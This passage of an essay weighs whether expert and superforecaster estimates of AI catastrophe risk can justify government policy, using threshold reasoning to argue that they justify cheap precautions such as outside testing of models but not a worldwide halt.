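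Narayanan and Kapoor draw a political conclusion as well as a technical one. A government that restricts what people may do must explain why, and in a liberal democracy it shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, some companies and users will bear most of the burden, and "experts said 10 per cent" doesn't justify it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel.

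Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no figure has the authority of an insurer's table, but this applies to low figures as much as high ones. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay in the newsletter formerly called AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty doesn't "cut both ways". He pointed out that they had confidently called restrictive policies unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities that nobody can calculate. A government that does nothing also relies on such a judgement. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that writing down probabilities lets people find out who has been consistently right about AI, although this works only for questions that are settled while someone is there to check.

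The best reply is that a government rarely needs an exact probability. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher working on the subject suggests asking how high the risk would have to be to change a given decision. A safety measure might, for example, remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but do as much harm as a million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, it would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 0.12 per cent. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' 3 per cent are both above that, so the two groups could agree on the measure without agreeing on the size of the risk. If the measure did as much harm as ten million deaths, the threshold would be 1.2 per cent and the two groups would disagree.

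The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The result calls for some caution because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, supported the survey.

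Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weak against cheap precautions, such as outside testing of new models, which are worth taking under almost any of the estimates. It is much stronger against using a p(doom) to justify a worldwide halt, which could delay medical treatments and other benefits for years. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on the disputed estimates. Supporters of a halt would do better to defend particular steps in their argument, such as the claim that training doesn't reliably instil the intended goals, because other people can test at least some of those steps.
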